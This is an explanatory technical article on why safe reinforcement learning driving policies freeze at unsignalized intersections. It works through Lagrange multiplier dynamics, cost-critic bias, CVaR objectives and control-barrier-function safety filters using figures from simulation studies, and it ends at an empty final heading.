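# Overcautious driving in safe reinforcement learning, and methods that act on the policy's confidence

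## What makes a learned driving policy safe, and when is it too cautious?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts and receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a separate measure of danger and tries to keep it under a limit. Researchers have applied both to autonomous driving, mostly in simulation. A recurring complaint is that the resulting cars wait, brake or stop when they could have gone. This complaint comes up most often at intersections without traffic lights, where the car has to decide when to cross.

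### A waiting car in numbers

Suppose a car at such an intersection is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The *state* is what the car observes at one moment, namely the position and speed of itself and the vehicles around it. An *action* is something the car can do next, such as accelerate or hold still. The *reward* is the score it receives after each action, and the *policy* is the learned rule that maps a state to an action.

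Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, simulated a simpler case, in which the car drives straight across one or two streams of crossing traffic. The policy picks one of six actions four times a second. The car drives as if the road were empty under "take way", aims to stop at the edge of the intersection under "give way", and follows one of up to four nearby cars under the other four actions. The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far side, −1 for a collision, and a small penalty for jerky driving.

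That reward has no term for time, so waiting is penalized only through the discount factor, a number just below 1 that shrinks every later reward. Hoel and colleagues set it to 0.99. If it applies at each decision, a goal reached ten seconds (forty decisions) later counts 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, times as much as one reached now.

The paper does not include this calculation, but its figures imply that, ignoring jerk, crossing now with collision probability *p* is worth about 1 − 2*p*. That beats a safe crossing ten seconds later whenever *p* is below roughly 0.17, so a policy that maximised this reward perfectly would accept up to about a one-in-six chance of a crash to save ten seconds. A designer can make the collision penalty larger, but then has to guess how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a crash. Safe RL lets the designer set a limit on danger instead.

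### The constrained decision problem

The standard way to write that limit down is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Alongside the reward *r*, every step now carries a *cost* *c* that scores danger. The task is to find the policy π that solves

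$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^{2}r_2+\cdots\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^{2}c_2+\cdots\right]\le d$$

Here *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, *c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, … are the costs, γ is the discount factor, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen when the car follows π. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average discounted reward among those whose average discounted cost is at most *d*, the *cost limit*.

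Whether a policy counts as safe then depends on what counts as cost. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, a preprint on simulated intersections without lights, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with constrained methods. For those methods, they set a cost of 5 for a collision or for leaving the road, plus a smaller cost based on closeness to other vehicles and to the road edge. The cost limit was 0.2. Ignoring discounting, that limit allows at most four collisions in a hundred episodes (an episode is one simulated attempt at the drive). But closeness counts toward the same limit, so a policy can reach it without ever touching another car.

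A positive limit on average cost permits some crashes by design. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that such a limit suits things like battery use or wear, where a little excess does no lasting harm. For collisions, they want the probability of any cost to be zero. That is a reasonable goal for a car, but if every way of crossing an intersection carries some small chance that another driver does something absurd, only policies that never cross can meet it. To let the car cross, designers have to accept some risk, either by setting the limit *d* above zero or by making assumptions about what other drivers will do.

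### Constraints in training and filters at run time

Engineers can enforce safety during training or while the car is driving. In training, they add a constraint that makes the policy itself cautious, usually through a Lagrange multiplier, a learned weight that converts expected cost into a penalty on reward. The trained policy then drives without another module checking its choices.

Engineers can instead leave the policy unchanged and add a *safety filter* that checks each action before the car carries it out. The policy proposes an acceleration and a steering angle, and the filter replaces them if they fail a safety condition. The condition often uses a control barrier function, which measures distance from danger, and limits how quickly that distance can shrink. Li and colleagues' filter chooses the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the condition. Kushwaha and colleagues note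 that engineers often use filters for requirements that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance to the next car, which a limit on average cost cannot guarantee.

Many systems combine constrained training with a safety filter, but it is still useful to distinguish them when studying caution, because they cause unnecessary stops in different ways. A car trained under a constraint stops because its policy has learned to stop, whereas a filter can override the policy's choice to go.

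### When waiting is too much

Waiting is sometimes the right action. Suppose the left turn takes five seconds, and an oncoming car 30 metres away is approaching at 10 metres a second. The car will arrive in three seconds, so the policy should wait. If the same car is 90 metres away, it will arrive in nine seconds, four seconds after the turn is over. If the risk of turning with that four-second margin is acceptable, a policy that still waits is overcautious.

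An action is *overcautious* if another action available at that moment would make more progress at acceptable risk, and an *overcautious policy* is one that waits, brakes or yields in such moments. Somebody has to choose the limit on acceptable risk, so two engineers with different values of *d* can disagree about the same car without either being wrong. Anyone who holds to the zero-cost standard will call very few waits overcautious. The comparison also has to use what the car could observe at the time. If a hedge hides the oncoming lane, waiting is not overcautious just because the lane turns out to be empty.

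This makes overcaution hard to measure, since a test drive records only the action the car took. A simulator could rewind to the same moment and try the alternative many times. The intersection studies cited here instead report rates over whole episodes, and the choice of rate matters a great deal.

Collision rate is the obvious candidate, and on its own it is useless for this purpose. A car parked at the stop line never causes a crossing collision. Li and colleagues therefore report several measures side by side:

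- *Success rate*: the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination without a violation or a timeout.
- *Frozen rate*: the share that time out because the car made too little progress.
- *Violation rate*: the share that end in a collision or a breach of traffic rules.
- *Average speed* of the car over the episode.

The paper's results show why a single number is not enough. The experiments compared a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism (soft actor-critic), a variant of the paper's system whose filter has a fixed strictness, and the full system, whose filter becomes stricter or looser with the policy's estimated uncertainty. In one task the car drove to random destinations in ordinary traffic, and in the other it turned left through denser traffic.

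| System in Li and colleagues' simulation | Task | Success | Frozen | Violation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | Random destination | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 m/s |
| Fixed filter | Random destination | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.8 m/s |
| Adaptive filter | Random destination | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.3 m/s |
| Fixed filter | Dense left turn | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% | 3.2 m/s |
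| Adaptive filter | Dense left turn | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.7 m/s |

With random destinations, the fixed and adaptive filters have nearly the same violation rate, 4.6% and 4.5%, but the adaptive filter completes the drive ten times as often. In the dense left turn, ranking by violation rate would favour the fixed filter, even though it fails to finish about nine drives in ten. The average smallest distance to another vehicle would also be misleading. With random destinations, it is 12.5 metres under the fixed filter and 6.3 metres under the adaptive one, because a car that hardly enters the intersection stays far from other vehicles.

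Frozen rate is also an imperfect measure of overcaution. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computes it as the share of episodes that end in neither a collision nor a success, with a time limit of 25 seconds, and links freezing to "overly conservative strategies". The measure catches severe overcaution but misses mild cases, because a car that hesitates for fifteen seconds and then crosses counts as a success. It also depends on the time limit. Hoel and colleagues ended their episodes after 20 seconds, and a different limit would turn some slow successes into freezes or the reverse. A timeout also doesn't prove that a safe gap was available, which the definition requires.

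Average speed partly reflects the lost time, but a higher speed is not always better. In Leng and colleagues' left-turn experiments, soft actor-critic without a safety mechanism averaged 12.28 metres a second and collided in 20.4% of episodes, while their risk-aware system averaged 8.51 metres a second and collided in 2.8%. A fair comparison of two policies looks at their progress at similar violation rates, which is why the random-destination rows of the table are so informative.

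### Two ways of being unsure

Whether waiting is overcautious depends on how risky it would be to go, which the policy can only estimate. That estimate can be poor for two unrelated reasons.

Suppose a horse-drawn cart approaches the intersection, and the training data contained no carts. The policy will still produce an action, because a neural network returns an output for any input, but it has learned nothing about how carts move. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having too little relevant training data. Adding drives with carts to the data would reduce it.

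Now suppose the oncoming vehicle is an ordinary hatchback, of a kind that appeared thousands of times in training. A million more examples might show that drivers in this position yield to a turning car 50% of the time, but the policy still could not predict what this driver will do. This *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the situation itself and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, make the same distinction using a hidden side road, from which a vehicle may or may not emerge, and a speeding driver, which a policy trained on normal traffic has never encountered.

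The two cases need different remedies. For the cart, an engineer can collect more data, or have the car give way until the data exist. More data won't help with the hatchback, so the car has to decide how much risk to accept, or wait a moment to see whether the other driver slows down.

A policy can have high confidence in its estimate that an action is unsafe. For example, a policy with ample experience of fast, dense traffic may estimate very accurately that pulling out now would end in a crash, in which case it should stay where it is. High confidence can justify going only when the policy also estimates that going is the better choice.

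### The 2024 claim about confidence and congestion

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving With Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang et al., 2024) states that most safe-RL approaches "make conservative decisions without knowing the confidence of the actions", and that this eventually leads to congested roads and slow journeys. Its algorithm, Lag-U, estimates epistemic uncertainty and uses it to adjust the safety constraint.

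When Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg raised the problem of missing confidence estimates in 2020, they were worried about recklessness. A policy trained on highways would still output a decision at an intersection, probably a bad one, with no sign that anything was wrong. Li and colleagues now argue that without an uncertainty estimate, a policy can be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, while a fixed filter overrules it in situations that it handles well. If the lack of an estimate can make a car either too bold or too timid, it does not explain timidity by itself, and something else must also be making the car brake too much.

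The word "most" may also be too strong. Leng and colleagues trained one of their comparison policies with a Lagrange multiplier, the textbook method of safe RL, and without any estimate of its own confidence. It froze in 2.2% of left turns and collided in 17.4%, so severe overcaution was not its main problem. One policy in one simulator cannot refute a statement about a whole field, but it shows that training under a constraint does not always make a policy severely overcautious.

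The sentence from 2024 contains two causal claims, and either could be true without the other.

According to the abstract, the approaches are conservative and lack a confidence estimate, but this doesn't establish that the lack causes the caution. Other explanations don't involve confidence. Wagner and colleagues attribute overly conservative behaviour to penalties that are too large, and a filter with too wide a margin would have the same effect. A proper test would hold the reward, the cost and the training fixed, give the safety decision access to a confidence estimate, and see whether the car freezes less at the same violation rate. It would also need a control in which the engineer loosens the penalty or the margin by a fixed amount. If the control does equally well, the caution came from an overly strict penalty or margin.

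The other claim is that overcaution causes congestion. Testing it requires measuring the queue behind the waiting car and the delays to the vehicles in it, while varying only the car's caution. Leng and colleagues say that freezing can harm traffic flow, which is plausible, but the rates they report describe only the car that is learning to drive. Those rates don't show whether other vehicles were delayed, since a car can freeze when there is no traffic behind it.

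## Why does training under a safety constraint teach a car to wait?

The cost limit *d* applies to a policy's average over many drives, but the car chooses one action at a time. Many constrained methods connect the two through a Lagrange multiplier, and the way training sets this multiplier can make the car wait when it could cross.

### From a cost limit to a score for each action

Write *J*ᵣ(π) for the average discounted reward of a policy π, and *J*꜀(π) for its average discounted cost. The *Lagrangian* turns the cost limit into a penalty:

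$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training looks for the policy that maximizes *L* and the multiplier that minimizes it. When the policy's cost exceeds *d*, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers *L* and the penalty grows. The penalty shrinks when the cost is below *d*, because the bracket is then negative and decreasing λ lowers *L*.

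The policy has no influence on the term λ*d*, so it drops out of the choice between actions. What remains is an estimate of future reward and an estimate of future cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate network called a *critic* learns each estimate. If *Q*ᵣ(*s*,*a*) is the reward critic's estimate for action *a* in state *s*, and *Q*꜀(*s*,*a*) is the cost critic's estimate, training pushes the policy toward the action with the highest score:

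$$\text{score}(s,a)=Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)$$

The multiplier is an exchange rate. At λ = 50, an action with an expected cost of 0.1 loses five points of reward.

To set λ, the algorithm measures the policy's average cost and takes a small step in the direction that lowers *L*:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{measured cost}-d)\bigr)$$

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier has a floor of zero because a negative value would reward the car for being in danger.

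A good fixed value of λ is hard to guess. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five fixed values on a simulated drone. At one cost limit, the resulting policies had costs ranging from 0.00 to 18.18, on a scale where anything up to 1 counted as safe. The paper reports that small multipliers led to policies that exceeded the limit, while large ones reduced reward.

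Solving for the best λ exactly doesn't work either. For a fixed policy with average cost *c*, the part of *L* that depends on λ is λ(*d* − *c*), which is linear in λ. The minimising λ is therefore infinite if *c* is slightly above the limit *d*, and zero if *c* is slightly below it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this jump occurs even when the cost estimates are exact. Updating λ in small steps avoids the jump but makes λ slow to respond.

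### When waiting outscores going

Suppose a car is at the edge of an intersection. Going has an expected reward of 10 and a true expected cost of 0.02. Waiting has a reward of 8 and no cost. The cost limit is 0.2, so going is well within it and waiting is overcautious.

With an accurate cost critic, going scores 10 − 0.02λ and waiting scores 8, so waiting scores higher once λ exceeds 100. If the critic overestimates the cost of going as 0.10, going scores 10 − 0.10λ, and waiting scores higher once λ exceeds 20.

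The multiplier can be 100 even when neither action comes near the limit, because it also reflects what the policy did earlier. Suppose that early in training the car drove recklessly, at an average cost of 1.2. With a step size of 0.01, each update added 0.01 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.01 to the multiplier, which reached 100 after 10,000 updates.

Now the car waits every time. Its measured cost is zero, so the multiplier λ changes by 0.01 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.002 per update. With an accurate critic, the car starts crossing again almost at once, because λ only has to fall below 100. With the overestimating critic, λ has to fall to 20, which takes 80 ÷ 0.002 = 40,000 updates. If training ends before then, the finished policy waits.

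The multiplier rose five times as fast as it fell, and even cost-free driving can't close that gap. Cost has no upper bound in this rule, but it can't go below zero, so the multiplier never falls by more than η*d* in one update. A larger η speeds up both the rise and the fall. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) found that two established Lagrangian methods were sensitive to this setting, which led to unstable training or a poor balance between reward and cost.

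The delay has a well-known counterpart in control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the standard update is *integral control*, in which λ is a running total of past excess cost. The total grows while cost is above the limit and peaks just as cost falls back to it, so the policy faces the heaviest penalty when it has just become safe enough. Cost then drops below the limit and stays there until the total has come back down.

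In a simulated robot task, Stooke and colleagues found that this cycle repeated throughout training, with the multiplier lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They were worried about the half of the cycle in which the robot breaks the limit, but a car would be overcautious in the other half, when the penalty is stricter than it needs to be. They damped the oscillation by adding two terms to the multiplier's update, one for the current excess over the limit and one for its trend.

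Waiting can satisfy a constraint in tasks other than driving. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared algorithms that had to reach a goal safely at low cost. The competing methods often reduced their cost by staying in safe but unproductive regions and never reaching the goal.

### What can keep the car waiting

The car in the example eventually recovers, but a limit near zero can prevent this because the multiplier's fastest rate of fall is proportional to the limit. At *d* = 0.01, the fall from 100 to 20 would take 800,000 updates. At *d* = 0, the multiplier cannot fall at all. *AutoCost* (2023) notes that a limit of zero amounts to requiring safety in every state. Some of the waiting under a strict limit is also intended. If crossing has a cost of 0.02 and the designer allows only 0.01, a car that faces this choice repeatedly may cross only about half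 the time.

A multiplier that never falls doesn't always ruin a policy, though. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes multipliers that increase when the car violates a constraint, and its pseudocode doesn't update them otherwise. The car still reached its destination in 91% of test drives in the MetaDrive simulator, a higher rate than with any method it was compared against. If violations become rare early in training, the multiplier stops rising before it does much harm.

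A car can also keep waiting because it lacks new data. The cost critic learns from the outcomes of the car's actions, so a car that never crosses collects no evidence that crossing is safe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) observes that overestimated costs tend to discourage exploration, and that policies avoid actions with high cost estimates, which limits how far the error spreads to other states. But avoiding an action can also leave its own cost estimate uncorrected.

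Two features of real training weaken this effect. Many algorithms add randomness to the policy's actions, so a waiting car will sometimes creep forward. They also keep a store of past experience, which may include earlier crossings. But the car drove badly when it made those crossings, so they may make crossing look more dangerous than it now is. New experience also eventually replaces them. Li and colleagues used a store of 100,000 steps, and their policy acted ten times a second. If each decision fills one slot, less than three hours of simulated waiting would replace everything in the store.

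Recovery also depends on which cost the algorithm uses to update the multiplier. The example used measured cost, but some algorithms use the cost critic's estimate. If the critic estimates the cost of standing still at 0.25, above the limit of 0.2, λ rises by 0.0005 per update even though the car is doing nothing dangerous. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier moves in the wrong direction whenever the true cost is under the limit and the estimate is over it.

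*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) sets the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode instead of an estimate. It argues that errors in the cost estimate do more harm than errors in the reward critic, because the cost estimate is compared with a fixed number, whereas the reward critic only has to rank actions correctly. In its experiments, bias in the cost estimate had been enough to prevent safe policies from forming.

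### Where overestimated costs come from

An uncorrected cost critic, by contrast, tends to underestimate cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 0.02, and the critic independently estimates each at 0.00 or 0.04 with equal probability. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 0.00 three times out of four and will average 0.01, half the true cost. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on two simulated robot tasks, where a standard Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic severely underestimated cost and did poorly at staying within the limit.

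Designers correct for this by raising the estimate. Li and colleagues trained two cost critics and used the larger of their estimates, to avoid underestimating violations and to leave a safety margin. In the worked example, if each critic outputs either 0.00 or 0.04 for an action, the larger value is 0.04 three times out of four and averages 0.03. With that estimate, waiting becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 67, compared with 100 for an exact critic.

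Whether the correction makes a car overcautious depends on how much underestimation it has to cancel. A small upward correction could leave the estimate about right. Wu and colleagues added a margin based on disagreement among several critics and found that a larger margin generally lowered cost but could also limit reward.

Overestimating cost does more harm when a system uses the estimate to rule out actions. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes a planner that searches through possible sequences of actions and discards those its safety critic rejects. The paper argues that the critic will overestimate or underestimate the cost of nearly every safety-critical choice, and that an overestimate removes the action from the search. Under a Lagrangian score, a large enough reward can still outweigh the overestimated cost, so the action can still be chosen.

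### Paying for closeness

Even with a perfect critic, a car would learn to hang back if the cost the critic predicts includes things other than crashes. Li and colleagues, for example, include a cost for closeness that starts at a distance of 3 and reaches its maximum at 1 (both presumably in metres), with a weight of 1.

If the charge rises evenly between those distances, a car 2 metres from another vehicle is charged 0.5 at each decision. At ten decisions a second, one second of this adds up to 5, the same as the charge for a collision. A tenth of a second at 2.6 metres is enough to reach the limit of 0.2. Vehicles pass close to one another at intersections, so the easiest way for a policy to satisfy such a limit is not to enter while others are there.

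There is still good reason to penalize closeness, because collisions are rare once a policy is half competent, and a critic trained only on crashes has few examples to learn from. Wu and colleagues attribute poor early cost estimates on one of their tasks to sparse costs. A closeness penalty gives the critic useful data on every drive, but it also means that an engineer who thinks of 0.2 as a tolerance for collisions has set a much stricter rule than they intended.

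Li and colleagues' reward also includes a penalty of 50 for a collision and a smaller one for coming within 2 metres of another vehicle. If the constrained methods trained on that same reward, they penalized the car twice for the same danger, once through the reward and once through the constraint. A well-adjusted multiplier would shrink to allow for this, but one that adjusts slowly might not.

### Training on the worst cases

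Some methods set the average aside and judge an action by its bad outcomes. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction β of cases. If *Z* is the total reward that follows an action, and *F*⁻¹(τ) is the value that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^{\beta}F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

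Suppose 99 crossings in 100 earn 10 points and one ends in a crash worth −30, while waiting always earns 8. Averaged over all cases (β = 1), going is worth 9.6, so the car goes. The worst quarter of cases (β = 0.25) contains the crash and 24 good crossings, which average (240 − 30) ÷ 25 = 8.4, so the car still goes. The worst tenth (β = 0.1) contains the crash and nine good crossings, which average 6, so the car waits. At β = 0.01, only the crash is left and going is worth −30. The crash risk is 1 in 100 throughout, but the car waits if the designer sets β below 0.2.

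Li and colleagues varied β from 0.1 to 1 in their own system, which trains on CVaR and has a safety filter that responds to uncertainty. Lower values generally reduced violations, and the violation rate went up at β = 1. But when β was too small, the policy treated normal situations as highly hazardous and the car froze. They settled on 0.25.

Very small values of β also made the system's uncertainty estimates fluctuate more. Its critic networks describe the range of possible rewards with 32 points, so at β = 0.1 the average uses only about three of them, and an error in any one can change it a lot. The filter acts on these uncertainty estimates, so noise in them may have caused some of the freezing. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the pessimistic training objective.

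### Five algorithms at the same intersection

If caution were a simple trade-off, algorithms that froze more would crash less. We can check this against Li and colleagues' comparison of existing methods. The simulated intersection joined four-lane roads, and the other vehicles predicted movements two seconds ahead and yielded according to right of way. The random-destination task used a standard traffic density of about 20 vehicles per kilometre. All the methods had networks of comparable size, and the constrained methods had the same cost limit. The training curves cover three runs of each method.

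Besides unconstrained soft actor-critic (SAC), the comparison includes four constrained methods:

- The *Lagrangian* method uses the score and update described above.
- *Feasible Actor Critic* (FAC) learns a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty can be high in one place and low in another.
- *Recovery RL* trains a task policy and a recovery policy. The recovery policy, which only minimises risk, takes over whenever estimated risk passes a threshold.
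- The *Unrolling Safety Layer* (USL) keeps the policy's action but nudges it, in up to 20 small steps, toward lower estimated cost.

The last column of the table is calculated from the other rates. It gives the share of violations among drives that didn't freeze.

| Method | Success | Frozen | Violation | Violations among unfrozen drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
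| Lagrangian | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| FAC | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 25.9% |
| USL | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

The Lagrangian method's violation rate was 8.7 percentage points lower than SAC's, and its freeze rate was 9.6 points higher, with nearly the same success rate. Most people would accept that trade-off, since a stuck car is better than a crashed one. But methods that froze more were not reliably safer. Recovery RL froze about three times as often as the Lagrangian method and had a slightly higher violation rate. USL almost never froze and had the lowest violation rate of the five methods.

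The last column is further evidence against Recovery RL. Of the drives in which its car did not freeze, about a quarter ended in a violation, compared with just over a fifth for SAC. If the car had frozen mainly in dangerous situations, those drives should have been safer than SAC's.

With only three runs, some of these differences could be noise. FAC's frozen rate has a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so its gap from the Lagrangian method means little. Recovery RL's gap is much larger than the spread in either method. In the denser left-turn task, Recovery RL had violations in slightly fewer drives than USL (15.8% versus 16.5%) but froze in far more (47.3% versus 1.9%).

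The methods' designs suggest some reasons for the differences. Li and colleagues attribute Recovery RL's caution to its rigid threshold. Its recovery policy also gets no reward for reaching the destination, so once it takes over, it has no incentive to move on. If the risk estimate included the penalty for closeness, an ordinary pass could have been enough to trigger the recovery policy. USL changes the action only as much as the cost estimate requires, so it keeps more of the original plan.

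*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for overcaution in FAC. A network that assigns a multiplier to every state can spread a high penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby. At an intersection, a car passes through these nearby states as it pulls out.

The slow decline of an inflated multiplier, as in the worked example, may have contributed little to the Lagrangian result. Li and colleagues started the multiplier at 0 and used a step size of 0.00001. At an average cost of 1.2, it would take 100,000 updates to reach 1. The penalty would have needed very long training or much higher costs to grow out of control, so the closeness charge and the larger-of-two estimate seem to be more likely explanations. None of the four constrained methods estimated its confidence, yet their frozen rates ranged from 0.0%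 to 42.0%, so the lack of a confidence estimate can't alone explain the differences between them.

Many of the cars that froze in this experiment had covered much of their route before time ran out, rather than standing at the edge of the intersection for the whole drive. Recovery RL's cars covered 91.3% of their routes on average. Even if every drive that ended in success or a violation had covered its full route, the frozen drives would still have averaged about 79%.

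The algorithms ranked differently in another simulator, MetaDrive, where Hu and colleagues tested several of them on 20 road maps that the policies had not seen in training. Each collision or departure from the lane added 1 to the cost, and closeness added nothing. Recovery RL, which froze most at Li and colleagues' intersection, was among the most reckless here. It had the highest success rate of the existing methods, 78%, but its average cost per drive was 14.18, almost as high as the 15.25 of an unconstrained policy. FAC succeeded in 68% of drives at an average cost of 3.29. The roads, the traffic and the definition of cost all differed between the two studies, so the comparison can't show which of them changed the ranking.

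In Hu and colleagues' experiments, one method with a fixed penalty completed only 52% of sharp left turns, while the unconstrained policy completed all of them. They report that the penalised car often left its lane to avoid a collision, so not all of the failures were cases of waiting. They didn't report a frozen rate.

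## Why do fixed safety filters stop a car that could go?

A fixed safety filter takes no account of the policy's confidence. It can overrule a policy that has learned to cross an intersection, leaving the car waiting there. In simulations at intersections without traffic lights, cars with fixed filters froze in 28% to 88% of drives, even though engineers design these filters to change the policy's action as little as possible.

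### How a filter changes an action

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, describe a typical filter. In their tests, it ran ten times a second:

1. The policy proposes an acceleration and a steering angle.
2. The filter predicts, from a simple model of the car's motion, where that action would put the car.
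3. It calculates a margin to each nearby vehicle and road edge, and tests whether any margin would shrink too fast.
4. If every margin passes, the car carries out the proposal. Otherwise an optimiser searches the actions that the car can physically perform and picks the one closest to the proposal that passes every test.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) calls this *action projection*. Other filters use *action replacement*, which swaps an unsafe action for a preset one, such as full braking. Projection should be gentler, since it might only reduce an acceleration from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared. How gentle it is in practice depends on which actions pass the tests.

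### What the barrier condition allows

Write *h*ₖ for the margin at check number *k*. A control barrier function usually limits how fast this margin can shrink through a condition that *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) gives as

$$h_{k+1}\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h_k,\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1$$

Here the engineer chooses λ, which is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier with the same symbol. If the margin starts above zero and the condition holds at every check, the margin never becomes negative. Smaller values of λ keep the vehicle further from the boundary, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes.

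Suppose the margin is 10 metres and the filter checks it ten times a second. With λ = 0.1, the next margin must be at least 9 metres, so the car can approach by 1 metre per check, or 10 metres a second. With λ = 0.02, the next margin must be at least 9.8 metres, so the car can approach at only 2 metres a second.

The permitted speed falls as the car gets closer. At a margin of 5 metres, it is 5 metres a second with λ = 0.1 and 1 metre a second with the stricter λ = 0.02. Shrinking the margin from 10 metres to 1 takes at least 2.2 seconds with λ = 0.1 and 11.4 seconds with λ = 0.02. Yu and colleagues counted a drive as frozen after 20 seconds, so a single approach with λ = 0.02 could take more than half of that time.

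If the filter accounts for the other vehicle's motion, it limits how fast the two vehicles approach each other. A margin based only on distance also doesn't show whether their paths will meet. Suppose an oncoming vehicle in the next lane is 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, travelling at 8 metres a second. If the margin is the distance between the two centres minus 2.5 metres, and λ is 0.1, the filter allows the car to drive forward at only about 1 metre a second, even though the vehicles would pass with a margin of 1.5 metres. Once the other vehicle is 5 metres ahead, even standing still violates the condition, and the car would have to reverse to satisfy it.

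Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because papers define the margin differently. Yu and colleagues subtract a squared safety distance from the squared distance between vehicles. When the vehicles are far apart, a 10% fall in squared distance is only about a 5% fall in distance, so the same λ allows roughly half the approach speed that it would with a margin based on plain distance.

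### When the conditions add up

Suppose the car is at a stop line, with one vehicle approaching from the left and another from the right. Each is 50 metres away by the filter's measure and closing at 10 metres a second, so each is five seconds away. Crossing takes three seconds, which leaves two seconds to spare.

With λ = 0.02, a 50-metre margin allows a closing speed of up to 10 metres a second. Both vehicles are already approaching at that speed, so the car must not move closer to either of them. Suppose they are slightly ahead of the car, at 80 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead. The car could pull out by heading 10 degrees to the right if only the left-hand vehicle were there, or 10 degrees to the left if only the right-hand one were. No forward direction satisfies both conditions, so the car has to stand still, even though it has time to cross.

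A tenth of a second later, both margins are 49 metres and the permitted closing speed is 9.8 metres a second. The other vehicles are still closing at 10, so standing still fails too, and the optimiser may have no solution. *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) warns that several barrier conditions can conflict even when every margin is large. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) gives a formal test of whether a single control input can satisfy all the conditions at once. There can be many conditions at an intersection. Yu and colleagues cover the car with three circles and compare each circle with the *N* nearest points on other vehicles. With *M* more conditions for the road edges, a single acceleration and steering angle must satisfy 3*N* + *M* conditions.

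Even one condition can be impossible to satisfy, because brakes have limits. The vehicles Xu and colleagues simulate can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. Suppose one of them approaches a stopped vehicle at 10 metres a second with a 10-metre margin, which λ = 0.1 just allows. At the next check, 0.1 seconds later, the margin is 9 metres, so the speed must have fallen to 9 metres a second. That would require braking at 10 metres per second squared. The filter therefore has no permitted action left, although the car could still stop in 8.3 metres.

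Raising λ can leave the car too little room to stop. With λ = 0.2, the condition allows the car to travel at 10 metres a second with only 5 metres of margin, although its stopping distance is 8.3 metres. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the condition checking only one step ahead, so it can start to require braking too late. A small λ avoids the problem but makes the car crawl toward every other vehicle.

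Some filters trigger an emergency stop when the optimiser finds no solution. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier filter that does this and note that the stop is not guaranteed to be safe. The stop would look like excessive caution to the driver behind, but the cause is a failed calculation.

Filters can also rule out gaps that exist on the road because of the shapes they use to represent vehicles. A circle that covers a car 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide has a radius of about 2.5 metres, so it extends 1.5 metres beyond each side. Two such cars passing with their centres 3.5 metres apart have 1.5 metres between them, but their circles overlap. Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of approximation can cause deadlocks. Covering each car with three smaller circles reduces the excess to about 0.26 metres on each side.

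### Preparing for the worst case

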